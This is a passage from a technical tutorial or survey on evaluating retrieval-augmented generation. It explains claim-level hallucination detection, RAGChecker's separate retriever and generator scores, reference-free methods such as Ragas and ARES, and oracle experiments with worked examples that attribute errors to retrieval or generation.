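2. Software divides the passages into overlapping windows of 25 sentences, and a judge compares every claim with every window. A contradiction in any window marks the claim as contradicted. Otherwise, one supporting window is enough.
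3. The judge checks every claim again with all the passages in view. If a window supported or contradicted the claim, the judge receives that window as a hint, but it has to find the evidence again in the full text.
4. If any claim fails, so does the answer.

If P2 and P3 fell into different windows, the second step would find no support for the claim that *A Farewell to Arms* came out later. The third step could combine the two dates.

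With GPT-4o mini as the judge, RT4CHART reached an F1 of 0.776 on RAGTruth++. The best of four existing detectors reached only 0.424 because it missed nearly three quarters of the faulty answers. But when Yu and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to find the errors in a single prompt, it scored 0.727, so most of the advantage over the existing detectors came from using a judge model. An investigator who has to explain a particular claim also needs to locate errors within the answer, and the full procedure was much better at this, with an F1 of 0.404 against 0.081.

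The second reading raised recall on RAGTruth++ from 0.655 to 0.718 with almost no loss of precision, but it left F1 unchanged on the larger re-annotated set. RAGTruth's sources average about 380 words, so a single window probably often contained all the evidence. The benefit could be larger for long documents. Checking an answer cost about one cent.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a fairly accurate checker produces mostly false alarms when unsupported claims are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and a checker catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It raises 40 correct flags and 95 false ones, so only about 30% of its flags are right (40/135). In general, if $\pi$ is the share of claims that are unsupported, $r$ the share of these that the checker catches, and $f$ the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags:

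$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1 - \pi) f}$$

For 80% of its flags to be right at the same recall, the checker could wrongly flag only about 1% of supported claims (10 claims) instead of 10%.

*HalluPeer* (2026) reports a real case in which errors were rare, although it covers reviews of scientific papers, not RAG answers. Annotators found hallucinations in 20 of 1,161 reviews. A trained detector caught all 20 but flagged 272 reviews, so only 7% of its flags were correct. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 85% and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the reviews without hallucinations, so more than four in five of its flags were correct. The better choice depends on whether someone has time to read the 272 reviews the trained detector flagged.

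A second check can remove many false alarms. The *MAM-AI* evaluation used a detector called Lynx, which caught nearly everything but also flagged refusals and incomplete answers. Only 36% to 57% of its flags were right. GPT-5 then reread each flagged answer, and the evaluators counted only contradictions and unsupported additions. In the example with 1,000 claims, a second check that kept 90% of the correct flags and cleared 90% of the false ones would leave 36 correct flags and about 10 false ones. The second check could not recover the 10 unsupported claims that the first checker had missed.

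False alarms also distort faithfulness scores. The first checker flags 135 of the 1,000 claims, so it would report 13.5% as unsupported when the true figure is 5%. Someone who knows the checker's error rates can correct for this:

$$\pi = \frac{\text{share flagged} - f}{r - f} = \frac{0.135 - 0.10}{0.80 - 0.10} = 0.05$$

The correction works only if the checker's error rates were measured on similar answers, because those rates can vary widely from one set of answers to another. *HalluDetect* (2025) reports that LettuceDetect, a model that marks unsupported words, caught 97% of the hallucinations in a legal chatbot's answers, but only 31% of its flags were right. It often flagged the chatbot's questions and suggestions. In Yu and colleagues' test on RAGTruth++, the same detector caught 23% of the faulty answers, and 92% of its flags were right. A developer should therefore label a sample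 of the system's own answers by hand before relying on a checker.

### Deleting, replacing and rewriting flagged claims

A system can also try to repair the claims it flags. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compares three ways of doing so on RAGTruth.

They first needed a detector to select faulty answers, so they trained two sizes of Llama 2 five times each, changing only the random seed. One run at each size produced no usable output. In the other runs, the larger model averaged an F1 of 78.8 and the smaller one 74.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A developer who trained each model only once could have concluded that either size was better.

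The best run flagged 916 of 2,700 answers, and human annotators had found errors in 740 of those 916. Mulakkayala and colleagues split the flagged answers into 7,926 claims, and a judge model marked 3,014 of them as unsupported. Among the claims they could match to the human annotations, the judge caught 86% of the unsupported ones, but only 40% of its flags were correct.

They then deleted each flagged claim, replaced it with a similar piece of the source, or had a model rewrite it. If a rewritten claim failed a further check, the system tried a replacement, and if that failed too, it deleted the claim. A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, assessed the results:

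| Repair | Claims remaining | Answers judged to contain an error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.4% |
| Deletion | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Replacement | 71.6% | 69.1% |
| Rewriting | 79.3% | 70.5% |

Deletion removed the most errors but also the most content. One claim gave the date of a woman's arrest and said she could face 15 years in prison, but the source mentioned only the prison term. Deletion lost both facts, while replacement and rewriting kept the prison term. Replacement once swapped a claim about a restaurant's atmosphere for a complaint about its menu, which appears in the table as a claim that remained. Rewriting kept about 80% of the text, compared with 64% for deletion, but the model could make new mistakes as it rewrote.

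The size of the improvement is uncertain. Deletion reduced the share of faulty answers by 39 percentage points according to one judge, 26 according to another and 4 according to a third. All three ranked the repairs in the same order. Nobody measured whether the repaired answers were still useful, so a system could improve its error score by deleting more, even if its answers became less useful.

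The repairs also changed 83.5% of the 176 flagged answers in which the annotators had found no error. Deletion removed about a quarter of the text from these answers, and rewriting removed about a tenth. Later annotators of RAGTruth found many errors, so some of these edits probably removed real ones, but the experiment cannot show how many.

Deleting the unsupported publisher from the Hemingway answer would remove a true fact that the user asked for. Searching again for a passage that names Scribner's might be a better repair. Whichever repair a system uses, the evidence record should keep the original answer, because the repaired one no longer contains the error that an investigator needs to trace.

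## Scoring the retriever and the generator separately

Comparing an answer with the retrieved passages can reveal unsupported claims, but not facts the retriever missed. Finding those requires a reference answer containing the facts a complete answer should state. RAGChecker, a 2024 framework by Ru and colleagues, compares the answer, the passages and the reference answer claim by claim, and scores the retriever and the generator separately.

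### Comparing three texts

A language model first splits both the answer and the reference answer into claims. A checker, with the weaknesses described in the last section, then makes four comparisons:

- *Answer claims with the reference answer*: which claims are correct?
- *Reference claims with the answer*: what did the answer leave out?
- *Reference claims with the passages*: which of the needed facts did the search find?
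- *Answer claims with the passages*: which claims have support, and in which passages?

For the Hemingway question, the reference answer might state that *A Farewell to Arms* appeared in 1929, that Charles Scribner's Sons published it, and that Hemingway based it on his war service. The passages support only the last claim, so the search found one of the three facts.

Each of the generator's four claims falls into a different category. The claim about the war service is correct and supported. The publisher is correct but unsupported, which RAGChecker classifies as self-knowledge. "It was his first novel" is incorrect and unsupported, so it counts as a hallucination. The year 1928 is incorrect but comes from P2, so it counts as noise that the generator repeated.

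RAGChecker treats a passage as relevant if it supports at least one claim in the reference answer. P2 gives the wrong date, so it counts as irrelevant even though it addresses exactly what the user asked.

### The formulas and a worked example

Suppose an answer contains ten claims, six correct and four incorrect. The retrieved passages support five of the correct claims. Of the incorrect ones, two come from a relevant passage, one from an irrelevant passage, and one has no support in any passage. The reference answer contains eight claims, and the retrieved passages contain six of them.

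Two of the scores need further assumptions. Suppose the system retrieved five passages, three of them relevant, and each correct claim matches exactly one reference claim. The answer then states five of the six reference claims the search found and one of the two it missed.

| Score | Number of | Divided by | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Retriever** | | | |
| Claim recall | Reference claims that the passages support | Reference claims | 6/8 = 75% |
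| Context precision | Relevant passages | Retrieved passages | 3/5 = 60% |
| **Generator** | | | |
| Faithfulness | Answer claims that the passages support | Answer claims | 8/10 = 80% |
| Context utilization | Reference claims that the passages support and the answer states | Reference claims that the passages support | 5/6 = 83% |
| Relevant noise sensitivity | Incorrect answer claims that a relevant passage supports | Answer claims | 2/10 = 20% |
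| Irrelevant noise sensitivity | Incorrect answer claims that an irrelevant passage supports | Answer claims | 1/10 = 10% |
| Hallucination | Incorrect answer claims that no passage supports | Answer claims | 1/10 = 10% |
| Self-knowledge | Correct answer claims that no passage supports | Answer claims | 1/10 = 10% |

RAGChecker also scores the answer as a whole. Precision, the share of answer claims that are correct, is 6/10. Recall, the share of reference claims that the answer states, is 6/8. The F1 score is 67%.

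Some of the scores are linked by definition. An unsupported claim is either correct or incorrect, so

$$\text{faithfulness} + \text{hallucination} + \text{self-knowledge} = 1$$

Hallucination and self-knowledge are both grounding errors, so a developer who looked only at the hallucination score would miss half of them in this example.

Recall also breaks down into what the generator took from the passages and what it stated without them:

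$$\text{recall} = \underbrace{\frac{6}{8}}_{\text{claim recall}} \times \underbrace{\frac{5}{6}}_{\text{utilization}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{8}}_{\text{without support}} = \frac{6}{8}$$

If a generator stays within its passages, the last term is zero, and recall cannot exceed claim recall however good the generator is.

The developer should start by reading the three passage-based claims marked incorrect, because they are the largest group of errors and may not be errors at all. If they are true but missing from the reference answer, precision is really 90%, and the developer should improve the search first, because it missed two of the eight needed facts, while the generator left out only one of the six it received. A better search would also supply a source for the self-knowledge claim, which would remove one of the two grounding errors.

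If the three claims really are wrong, the developer could try giving the generator fewer or smaller passages. Ru and colleagues recommend this for reducing noise, though it tends to lower claim recall. A warning in the prompt may not be enough. When they told generators that documents might contain errors and asked them to use as much relevant information as possible, noise sensitivity rose from 35.4% to 38.1%, and context utilization rose from 59.2% to 63.7%.

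### The 2024 study and its human ceiling

Ru and colleagues scored eight systems on 4,162 questions from ten domains, including finance, biomedicine and novels. The systems combined two retrievers with four generators. The retrievers were BM25, a standard word-based search, and E5-Mistral, a meaning-based search. The generators were GPT-4, Mixtral 8x7B and two sizes of Llama 3. These generators are now old, so the absolute scores are mainly of historical interest.

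To test the scores, annotators compared 280 pairs of answers. RAGChecker's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the annotators' overall preferences. The correlation between two annotators was 0.70, which Ru and colleagues treat as the ceiling. The best score from an existing framework had a correlation of 0.48. RAGChecker was further from the ceiling on correctness alone, where its correlation was 0.50 and the correlation between annotators was 0.64.

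The annotators also saw GPT-4's comparison of each answer with the reference answer, which may have biased their judgments towards scores based on that reference. Because they judged only the quality of answers, the result supports precision, recall and F1 as measures of quality, but it doesn't show that claim recall or noise sensitivity can identify the faulty stage.

Claim recall may measure more than the search. Brabant (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, tested several sets of scores on one telecommunications company's question-answering system, using 96 questions. Claim recall correlated at nearly 0.7 with people's ratings of the final answers, while a conventional measure of the search, the share of annotated evidence words it returned, correlated at only 0.35. Brabant suspects that claim recall also reflects how hard the question is or how easily the answer can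 be extracted from the passages. Comparing several systems on the same questions would reduce this problem, but Brabant had only one.

### Generator scores change with the retriever

Ru and colleagues' results for GPT-4 show what happened when only the retriever changed. All figures are percentages.

| Score | BM25 | E5-Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Claim recall | 74.0 | 83.5 |
| Context precision | 52.3 | 61.8 |
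| Faithfulness | 87.9 | 92.9 |
| Context utilization | 61.4 | 60.4 |
| Relevant noise sensitivity | 26.2 | 28.9 |
| Irrelevant noise sensitivity | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Hallucination | 8.7 | 5.7 |
| Self-knowledge | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Precision | 61.0 | 62.0 |

The generator and its instructions were the same in both columns, yet faithfulness rose by 5 points and hallucination fell by a third. Faithfulness also rose for the other three generators, by 2.7 to 4.3 points. The gains were largest where the search improved most. With GPT-4, claim recall rose by 16.9 points and faithfulness by 9.2 on finance questions, compared with 0.4 and 2.0 points on Wikipedia questions.

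Faithfulness can rise even if the generator writes the same answer. If a better search had added a passage naming Scribner's, the same Hemingway answer would have scored 3/4 instead of 2/4. The generator may also write differently when it has better evidence. One way to separate the two effects is to score the old answer against the new passages, since any improvement in that score cannot come from a change in the writing.

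With the better retriever, the total share of incorrect claims fell only from 39% to 38%. Hallucinated claims, which are incorrect claims not found in the passages, fell by 3.0 points, but incorrect claims found in the passages rose by 2.1 points. Ru and colleagues suggest that relevant noise rose because generators rely on all of a relevant passage, including the parts that don't help. It may also have risen because more of the passages were relevant, which gave incorrect claims more chances to match one.

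A generator's score therefore depends on the passages it was given. Mixtral was more faithful than GPT-4 when both used the same retriever, by 4.1 points with BM25 and 2.3 with E5-Mistral. But GPT-4 with E5-Mistral (92.9% faithful) scored higher than Mixtral with BM25 (92.0%), so comparing only those two results could make GPT-4 look like the more faithful generator.

When the search finishes before the writing begins, the retriever can affect the generator's scores, but not the reverse. Claim recall with BM25 was 74.0% for every generator because the passages were already fixed. Each generator's context utilization changed little between retrievers, by at most 1.4 points.

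A newer generator showed the same dependence on retrieval. In *Metadata-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Question Answering*, Dadopoulos, Ladas and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini to answer 150 questions about company filings. Adding word-based search and a reranker to a simple meaning-based search raised claim recall from 45.9% to 50.7%, raised faithfulness from 76.4% to 81.7%, and reduced hallucination from 18.5% to 12.2%.

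Dadopoulos and colleagues next added machine-written notes to each passage before indexing it, covering details such as its topics and the questions it could answer. Claim recall fell to 48.2% and faithfulness to 77.5%, but F1 rose from 38.9% to 44.1%. A developer who looked only at claim recall and faithfulness would have rejected a change that improved the answers. They suggest that the notes helped the generator reason about the passages.

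Claim recall may also have been misleading in this test. With the notes, the answers stated 70.3% of the reference claims (recall), although the passages were judged to support only 48.2% (claim recall). Recall was higher than claim recall in all 12 configurations. Many of the questions need a calculation, so the reference answer may give a ratio when the passages contain only the two figures. A checker could then count the search as a failure even though it retrieved both figures. The generator may also have learned some of the figures in training.

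Raising claim recall may do little for the answers, even when it measures the search well. Ru and colleagues raised claim recall from 61.5% to 77.6% by retrieving 20 passages instead of 5, but F1 rose only from 51.7% to 53.4%. In Muthyam's experiment, answers were best with a moderate number of passages and got worse with more, although the evidence reached the prompt more often. *Beyond Relevance* (2026) found that retrieval scores reliably predicted the quality of the final output, but that complex or repeated searches could weaken the link.

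### "Incorrect" means absent from the reference answer

RAGChecker counts a claim as incorrect if the reference answer does not support it, even if the claim is true. *Noise Sensitivity*, a documentation page for the widely used evaluation library Ragas, gives the example of a question about what the Life Insurance Corporation of India is known for. One claim in the answer is that the company contributes to the country's financial stability. A retrieved passage supports this claim, but the reference answer omits it, so it counts as incorrect and the noise score is one in three.

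This problem is probably worse for broad questions, because no reference answer can list everything worth saying. On questions about AI research, GPT-4 with BM25 averaged 18 claims per answer, and its relevant noise sensitivity was 45.0%. On questions about writing and English usage, it averaged 10 claims and scored 17.5%. Some of the difference may be real error, but much of the "noise" in the longer answers could be true and useful.

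RAGChecker also treats a claim that contradicts the reference answer the same as one the reference merely omits, a limitation Ru and colleagues acknowledge. Their checker can distinguish the two, so a developer could report them separately and work on the contradictions first.

### Scoring without a reference answer

Writing reference answers takes time, and a live system receives questions for which nobody has written one. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, proposed three scores that need only the question, the passages and the answer. One is faithfulness, and another, context relevance, is the share of sentences in the passages that a model considers crucial to answering the question. For answer relevance, a model reads the answer and generates $n$ questions $q_i$ that it might be answering. Software then measures how similar each one is to the user's question $q$:

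$$\text{answer relevance} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{sim}(q, q_i)$$

A false answer can score well on this measure if it addresses the right question.

Es and colleagues compared the scores with human judgments on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. The scores agreed with people on which of two items was better in 95% of cases for faithfulness, 78% for answer relevance and 70% for context relevance. The faithfulness test was fairly easy, because one answer in each pair came from a model that had not seen the article. *ragR* (2026) reimplements Ragas-style scores in another programming language. Its scores also generally agreed with two annotators, but less so for scoring passages and identifying unsupported statements. The Ragas library has since added scores that use a reference answer, including the noise score from RAGChecker.

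TruLens' *The RAG Triad* recommends nearly the same three checks under the names context relevance, groundedness and answer relevance. According to TruLens, an application that does well on all three is free of hallucination up to the limit of its knowledge base. This claim is too strong because the checkers make mistakes. Even with perfect checkers, the three scores would not show whether the search missed something important.

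Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues (2023), in *ARES*, address the checkers' mistakes. They train a small judge model for each of three similar scores, using questions and answers that a language model generates from the system's own documents. People then label about 150 examples, which a statistical method uses to correct the judges' averages. In its simplest form:

$$\text{corrected average} = \text{judge's average on unlabelled cases} + \text{average of (human} - \text{judge) on labelled cases}$$

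Suppose a judge passes 80% of the unlabelled answers, and on the labelled ones it passes 85% while people pass 75%. Subtracting the judge's 10-point excess gives a corrected average of 70%. The method also gives a confidence interval, which helps a developer decide whether a difference between two systems is more than chance. On one set of human-labelled answers, ARES estimated the average rate of hallucination to within 2.5 percentage points. The method corrects only averages, so the judge's verdict on a particular answer can still be wrong.

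All these methods can detect grounding errors, because measuring faithfulness does not require a reference answer, but without one they lose much of the diagnosis. In the example with ten claims, a perfect reference-free checker would still measure 80% faithfulness, but it could not distinguish the correct unsupported claim from the incorrect one. It would accept the three incorrect claims from the passages as faithful. It also could not detect that the search missed two needed facts or that the generator did not use one it had received.

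Newer reference-free methods try to recover the missing facts by working from the question. Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and Theobald (2026), in *RAGVUE*, have a model list the aspects that a good answer should address. They then measure coverage for the search and completeness for the answer:

$$\text{retrieval coverage} = \frac{\text{aspects that the passages support}}{\text{all aspects}} \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\text{aspects that the answer addresses}}{\text{all aspects}}$$

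This should work well for the Hemingway question, because the user names the date, the publisher and the source of inspiration. It works less well when the question doesn't indicate how much there is to find. If a user asks for the side effects of a drug and the passages list three of five, a model given only the question has no obvious way to detect that two are missing.

RAGVUE's test suggests that coverage scores can also be too low. Murugaraj and colleagues built 100 cases from a dataset of yes-or-no questions and used the dataset's supporting facts as the passages. The evidence should therefore have been largely complete, but coverage averaged only 0.50. In one case, asked whether the members of the band The Police could perform lawful arrests, the generator answered "Yes" but said it lacked strong evidence. Murugaraj and colleagues conclude that the search was correct and the generator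 was at fault, since all the passages were relevant. But RAGVUE gave the same passages a coverage of 0.33, which would normally suggest a failed search. A developer relying on that score could have spent time improving a retriever that had already found the facts.

RAGVUE can repeat the scoring with different judge models and settings and report how far the results differ, so a developer can review unstable cases by hand. This check does not reveal mistakes that all the judges share.

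Choi, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability*, also divide the question into smaller ones. They argue that fixed reference answers limit RAGChecker to questions with definite answers. Their scores agreed with human judgments better than RAGChecker's did on eight datasets. But the annotators followed the same steps as the new method, labelling which parts of the question each passage and claim addressed. That gave the method an advantage over RAGChecker, which measures agreement with a reference answer.

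## Replacing one stage while holding the other fixed

Stage scores describe the passages and the answer from one run. To learn how much a better search would improve the answers, a developer has to run the generator again with better passages.

### Three runs with the same generator

The usual experiment puts each question to the same generator three times: without passages, with the passages the retriever found, and with oracle evidence. If $A$ is the percentage of correct answers in a run, the differences have these meanings:

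| Difference | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{retrieved}}$ | What better retrieval could add with this generator |
| $100 - A_{\text{oracle}}$ | Errors that remain when the generator has the evidence |
| $A_{\text{retrieved}} - A_{\text{none}}$ | What the retrieved passages add to model memory |

Suppose a user asks only who published *A Farewell to Arms*. The generator names Scribner's from memory when given no passages, abstains when given the three Hemingway passages, and answers Scribner's again when given a passage that names the publisher. The retriever was therefore at fault. Because the generator can name the publisher without any passages, a correct answer alone would not prove that the search had worked.

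The last difference in the table can be negative. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a test in which a generator correctly answered 83.7% of questions about well-known subjects without passages, and about six percentage points fewer with passages from a normal search. For eight questions that it had answered correctly without passages, the search missed the evidence and the generator failed to give the correct answer. When asked which team Kaepernick played for, it named the San Francisco 49ers without passages but replied "Not enough information" with them. When given three true but off-topic passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs.

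Retrieval looks harmful here only because the score counts every abstention as a failure. Under the prompt, the generator had to answer from the passages alone, so abstaining was correct when the passages lacked the answer. The run without passages needed a different instruction, so part of the six-point difference may come from the change in wording.

Most published experiments that replace one stage and hold the other fixed report mainly accuracy. To study grounding errors, a developer also needs to compare the claims in each run with the passages supplied in that run, because the stage that limits accuracy may not be the one to repair first if the aim is fewer unsupported claims.

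### A two-by-two example

Suppose the developer has 100 questions and a second, better generator. There are four combinations, with these numbers of correct answers:

| | Retrieved passages | Oracle evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Current generator | 60 | 80 |
| Better generator | 66 | 95 |

Replacing both stages adds 35 correct answers. How many of these the developer credits to retrieval depends on which stage changes first:

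| Order of replacement | Credit to retrieval | Credit to generation |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence first | 80 − 60 = 20 | 95 − 80 = 15 |
| Generator first | 95 − 66 = 29 | 66 − 60 = 6 |
| Average of the two orders | 24.5 | 10.5 |

The average is called the Shapley value, and it is used in game theory to divide a joint gain. Each contributor's share is the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the contributors could join. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) uses the same method to divide the credit for each word of an answer among the retrieved documents.

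The two orders disagree because each replacement is worth more when the other is in place. The size of this interaction is

$$95 - 80 - 66 + 60 = 9$$

If neither replacement ever spoils a correct answer, the 9 is the minimum number of questions that need both replacements. Oracle evidence alone repairs 20 questions and the better generator alone repairs 6, so at most 26 questions need only one replacement. Together the replacements repair 35, which is 9 more.

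An interaction can also be negative, which happens when either repair would be enough. Chong tested four additions to a RAG pipeline and found that the completeness check and one other addition each helped less when the other was switched on. Testing one addition at a time would have missed this interaction, which was −0.12 points, compared with +0.39 for the check's average effect.

Averaging divides the credit evenly, but it is a poor guide to what to do next. A developer who can make only one change should compare the gains from each change alone, which are 20 for retrieval and 6 for generation. The shares also depend on the replacements chosen, which in this example are ideal evidence and a generator that is better but not ideal. If a still stronger generator scored 75 with the retrieved passages and 99 with oracle evidence, the average credit would be 22 for retrieval and 17 for generation,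 although the retriever and the original generator had not changed.

### Five experiments with conflicting results

Researchers published several experiments of this kind in 2026 and reached different conclusions about which stage is the bigger problem. Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (*Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, 2026) conclude that generators mostly ignore retrieved evidence. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* attributes the problem to retrieval. Pandey (*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, 2026) attributes it to the generators, at least when they are small. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (*Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources*, 2026) describe a system that answers nearly every question when given the right evidence. Ying, Wang and colleagues (*Retrieval-Infused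 Reasoning Sandbox*, 2026) find large losses even when the right documents are in the prompt.

| Study | Questions | Generators | Conditions | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues, January | Theoretical science | 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro | No evidence; relevant documents with distractors; relevant documents only; list of needed concepts | 55.9%, 51.2%, 62.9% and 75.4% correct |
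| Pandey, March | 756 general-knowledge questions | Four models with 0.36 to 7 billion weights | No passages; retrieved; oracle | Largest model, on questions it could not answer alone: 0%, 8.0% and 14.6% correct |
| Elchafei and colleagues, April | 1,500 medical and 3,000 general, split into about 35,000 sub-questions | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3 8B | Passages only; passages and memory; memory only | Medical: evidence "overridden" in 28.4%, retrieval "failure" in 7.0% |
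| *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, October | 50 about news articles | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash | Ten retrieved passages; all needed articles plus 20 others | 60%, 48% and 44% correct with search; 86%, 82% and 78% with all needed articles |
| Choi, Hwang and colleagues, October | 1,680 about a simulated retail business | Apparently gpt-oss-120B | The system's own evidence; oracle evidence | 22% to 86% correct with its own evidence; 97% to 99% with oracle evidence |

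### Does "overridden" mean that the generator ignored evidence?

Elchafei and colleagues divide each question into sub-questions, which they call facets, and retrieve five passages for each. The generator then answers each sub-question in three modes. In strict mode it may use only the passages and must reply NO_ANSWER if they do not clearly support an answer. In soft mode it may combine them with its own knowledge, and in the third mode it receives no passages. The pattern of successes and failures determines the label:

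| Label | Condition | Medical | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | The search finds nothing relevant, and strict mode gives no answer | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Overridden | The search finds relevant passages and strict mode fails, but soft mode or memory alone succeeds | 28.4% | 42.3% |
| Misalignment | The passages are on the topic but contradict the answer or fail to support it | 7.5% | 0.7% |
| Helpful | Memory alone fails, and strict mode succeeds | 38.1% | 37.6% |
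| Robust | All three modes give correct and consistent answers | 19.0% | 13.6% |

Elchafei and colleagues conclude from the ratio of 28.4 to 7.0 that the main difficulty is getting generators to use evidence, not finding it. But the "overridden" pattern would also appear when the evidence is missing and the model answers from memory, as with the question about Hemingway's publisher. The three passages are about the right author and novel, so a search would rate them as relevant. In strict mode the generator abstains, and in soft mode it names Scribner's from memory. The sub-question would count as overridden even though the passages contain no evidence about a publisher.

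The example question in the paper's appendix is which Oklahoma player in the 1951 Sugar Bowl, a college football game, went on to win the Heisman Trophy. The GPT-style free answers to both sub-questions are correct, since Billy Vessels played in the game and won the trophy in 1952. Strict mode returned NO_ANSWER both times. An entailment model scored the passages' support for the free answers at 0.00 and 0.103, on a scale from −1 (contradicted) to 1 (supported). The paper labels both sub-questions "overridden" because the passages were similar to them (0.82 and 0.77), yet its explanation of the second label calls the retrieved evidence insufficient. So the search had probably missed the facts. If so, the soft-mode answers would still be grounding errors, but a better search could have prevented them.

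One example does not show how common such cases are, and another part of the appendix suggests that they are only part of the category. The support scores of overridden medical sub-questions cluster at both ends of the scale, not around zero. A high score means that the passages supported the soft-mode answer, so the failure in those cases was that strict mode did not give it. Only the strongly contradicted answers fit the ordinary meaning of "overridden". Even these need checking, because the method takes the highest score over all the passages. A strongly negative score means that every passage seemed to contradict the answer, which may sometimes be the entailment model's mistake.

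The 28.4% therefore mixes missing evidence, needless refusals and genuine overriding in unknown proportions. The 7.0% also reflects more than retrieval, because the failure rate varies greatly with the generator. On the medical questions, it was 20.6% for Gemini, 0.2% for GPT-4o mini and 0.1% for Llama, although all three used the same sub-questions and the same retriever.

Elchafei and colleagues also point out that answers from memory alone often scored higher than answers in strict mode. On complex medical questions, Gemini's overlap with the reference answers was 0.340 from memory and 0.176 in strict mode. They attribute such differences to poor use of evidence, but a generator that abstains as instructed whenever the search fails would produce them too, as the Kaepernick question shows.

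An oracle run, which gives the generator the sentences that contain the needed facts, could separate these explanations. HotpotQA comes with these sentences, and Elchafei and colleagues used them to write the sub-questions. If the generator failed in strict mode with the retrieved passages but succeeded with these sentences, the failure would come from the retriever. If it failed with both, the failure would come from the generator. Labelling each set of passages as sufficient or insufficient instead would take less work.

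### Questions that need several facts

The evidence that retrieval is at fault is strongest for questions whose answers depend on several documents. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* tested retrieval on 2,255 questions that each need two to four facts from a collection of 609 news articles. A search that returned ten passages found at least one needed fact for 82% of the questions, but every needed fact for only 19%.

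In the 50-question pilot, supplying all the needed articles instead of 10 retrieved passages raised accuracy by 26 points for GPT-5 and by 34 for each of the other two models. The needed articles were mixed with 20 others, about 241,000 characters in total, so the generators still had to find the facts. Retrieving 200 passages gave them a similar amount of text and found every needed fact for 90% of the questions. The accuracy gaps between supplying the articles and retrieving passages then shrank to 10, 8 and 12 points, which suggests that missing facts explain most of the original gaps. The rest may come from facts that were still missing or from splitting the articles into passages. These smaller gaps are uncertain because, with 50 questions, one answer changes a score by two points.

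The search had to cover all 609 articles, while the oracle condition contained only about two dozen. The paper acknowledges that the gap between the two conditions combines finding the right articles, finding the passages in them and reading. If splitting the documents and searching them both count as retrieval, the whole gap is still a fair estimate of the loss due to retrieval. But it does not show how much of that loss comes from finding the article and how much from finding the passage, or that reading whole documents beats searching when both start from the same documents.

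A second test did use the same pool. Each question concerned one of 11 research papers, and the generator received either all the papers or three paragraphs retrieved from them. On the 38 answerable questions, the five models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 out of 1 with the full papers, which was 0.05 to 0.13 more than with the better of two ways of presenting the retrieved paragraphs. Even with the full papers, each model fell at least 0.30 short of a perfect score, which is more than any model gained from receiving them. Some of that shortfall may reflect strict grading or incomplete reference answers, but the paper's title fits its news questions better than this test.

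The models refused to answer 24% to 40% of the answerable questions when given retrieved paragraphs in a plain list, compared with 13% to 18% when given the full papers. Refusing was correct on the 12 unanswerable questions, so refusing more often raised their scores there. This made the two conditions look roughly equal over all 50 questions and nearly hid the difference between them.

The pilot also suggests that some correct answers may not have been grounded in the retrieved passages. With ten retrieved passages, GPT-5 answered 30 of the 50 news questions correctly, but the search had found all the annotated facts for only 14 of the 50. GPT-5 therefore gave at least 16 correct answers without all the annotated evidence. Some of the missing evidence may have been unnecessary, but the model may also have guessed or answered from memory.

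### Stronger and weaker generators

The same paper repeated the news test with three open-weight models and 200 questions. Each model answered once when prompted for only an answer and once when prompted for an answer and the supporting lines. The table compares ten retrieved passages with the oracle condition.

| Generator | Prompt asks for | Correct with search | Correct with oracle | Gain | Still wrong with oracle |
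|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Answer | 53.0% | 88.0% | 35.0 | 12.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | Answer and lines | 52.5% | 88.5% | 36.0 | 11.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Answer | 47.5% | 75.0% | 27.5 | 25.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Answer and lines | 41.5% | 54.0% | 12.5 | 46.0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Answer | 43.5% | 75.5% | 32.0 | 24.5 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Answer and lines | 28.5% | 48.2% | 19.7 | 51.8 |

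For GLM-5.2, retrieval is the larger problem with either prompt. For Nemotron, it depends on whether the prompt asks for citations, even though the search is identical. Better evidence would fix most of Nemotron's errors when the prompt doesn't ask for citations, but when it does, more than half the answers stay wrong even with all the needed articles in the prompt. Such a result applies to a particular generator and prompt, and may no longer hold after a developer changes either.

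Pandey's small models are the extreme case. He first asked each model every question without passages, and counted a question as known if the model answered it correctly. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 14.6% of its unknown questions correctly with oracle evidence and 8.0% with search results. It answered only 58.4% of its known questions correctly with oracle evidence and 48.8% with search results. Across both groups, its accuracy was 18.5% without passages, about 15.5% with search results and 22.7% with oracle evidence.

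Pandey concludes that even perfect retrieval would help such models very little, but his oracle evidence was probably far from perfect. A passage counted as oracle evidence if it contained the text of a reference answer, and Muthyam points out that short answers such as "South" or "5,000" can appear in unrelated passages.

The problem is probably severe in Pandey's experiment, because the collection held only about 2% of English Wikipedia, sampled by article. Most of the articles that answer the questions must have been missing, yet 75.6% of the questions had a matching passage. Many of those matches were presumably incidental, a possibility Pandey mentions as a limitation. He removed the lowest-scoring 15% of oracle passages and found almost no change, but removing so few would not help much if most matches were incidental.

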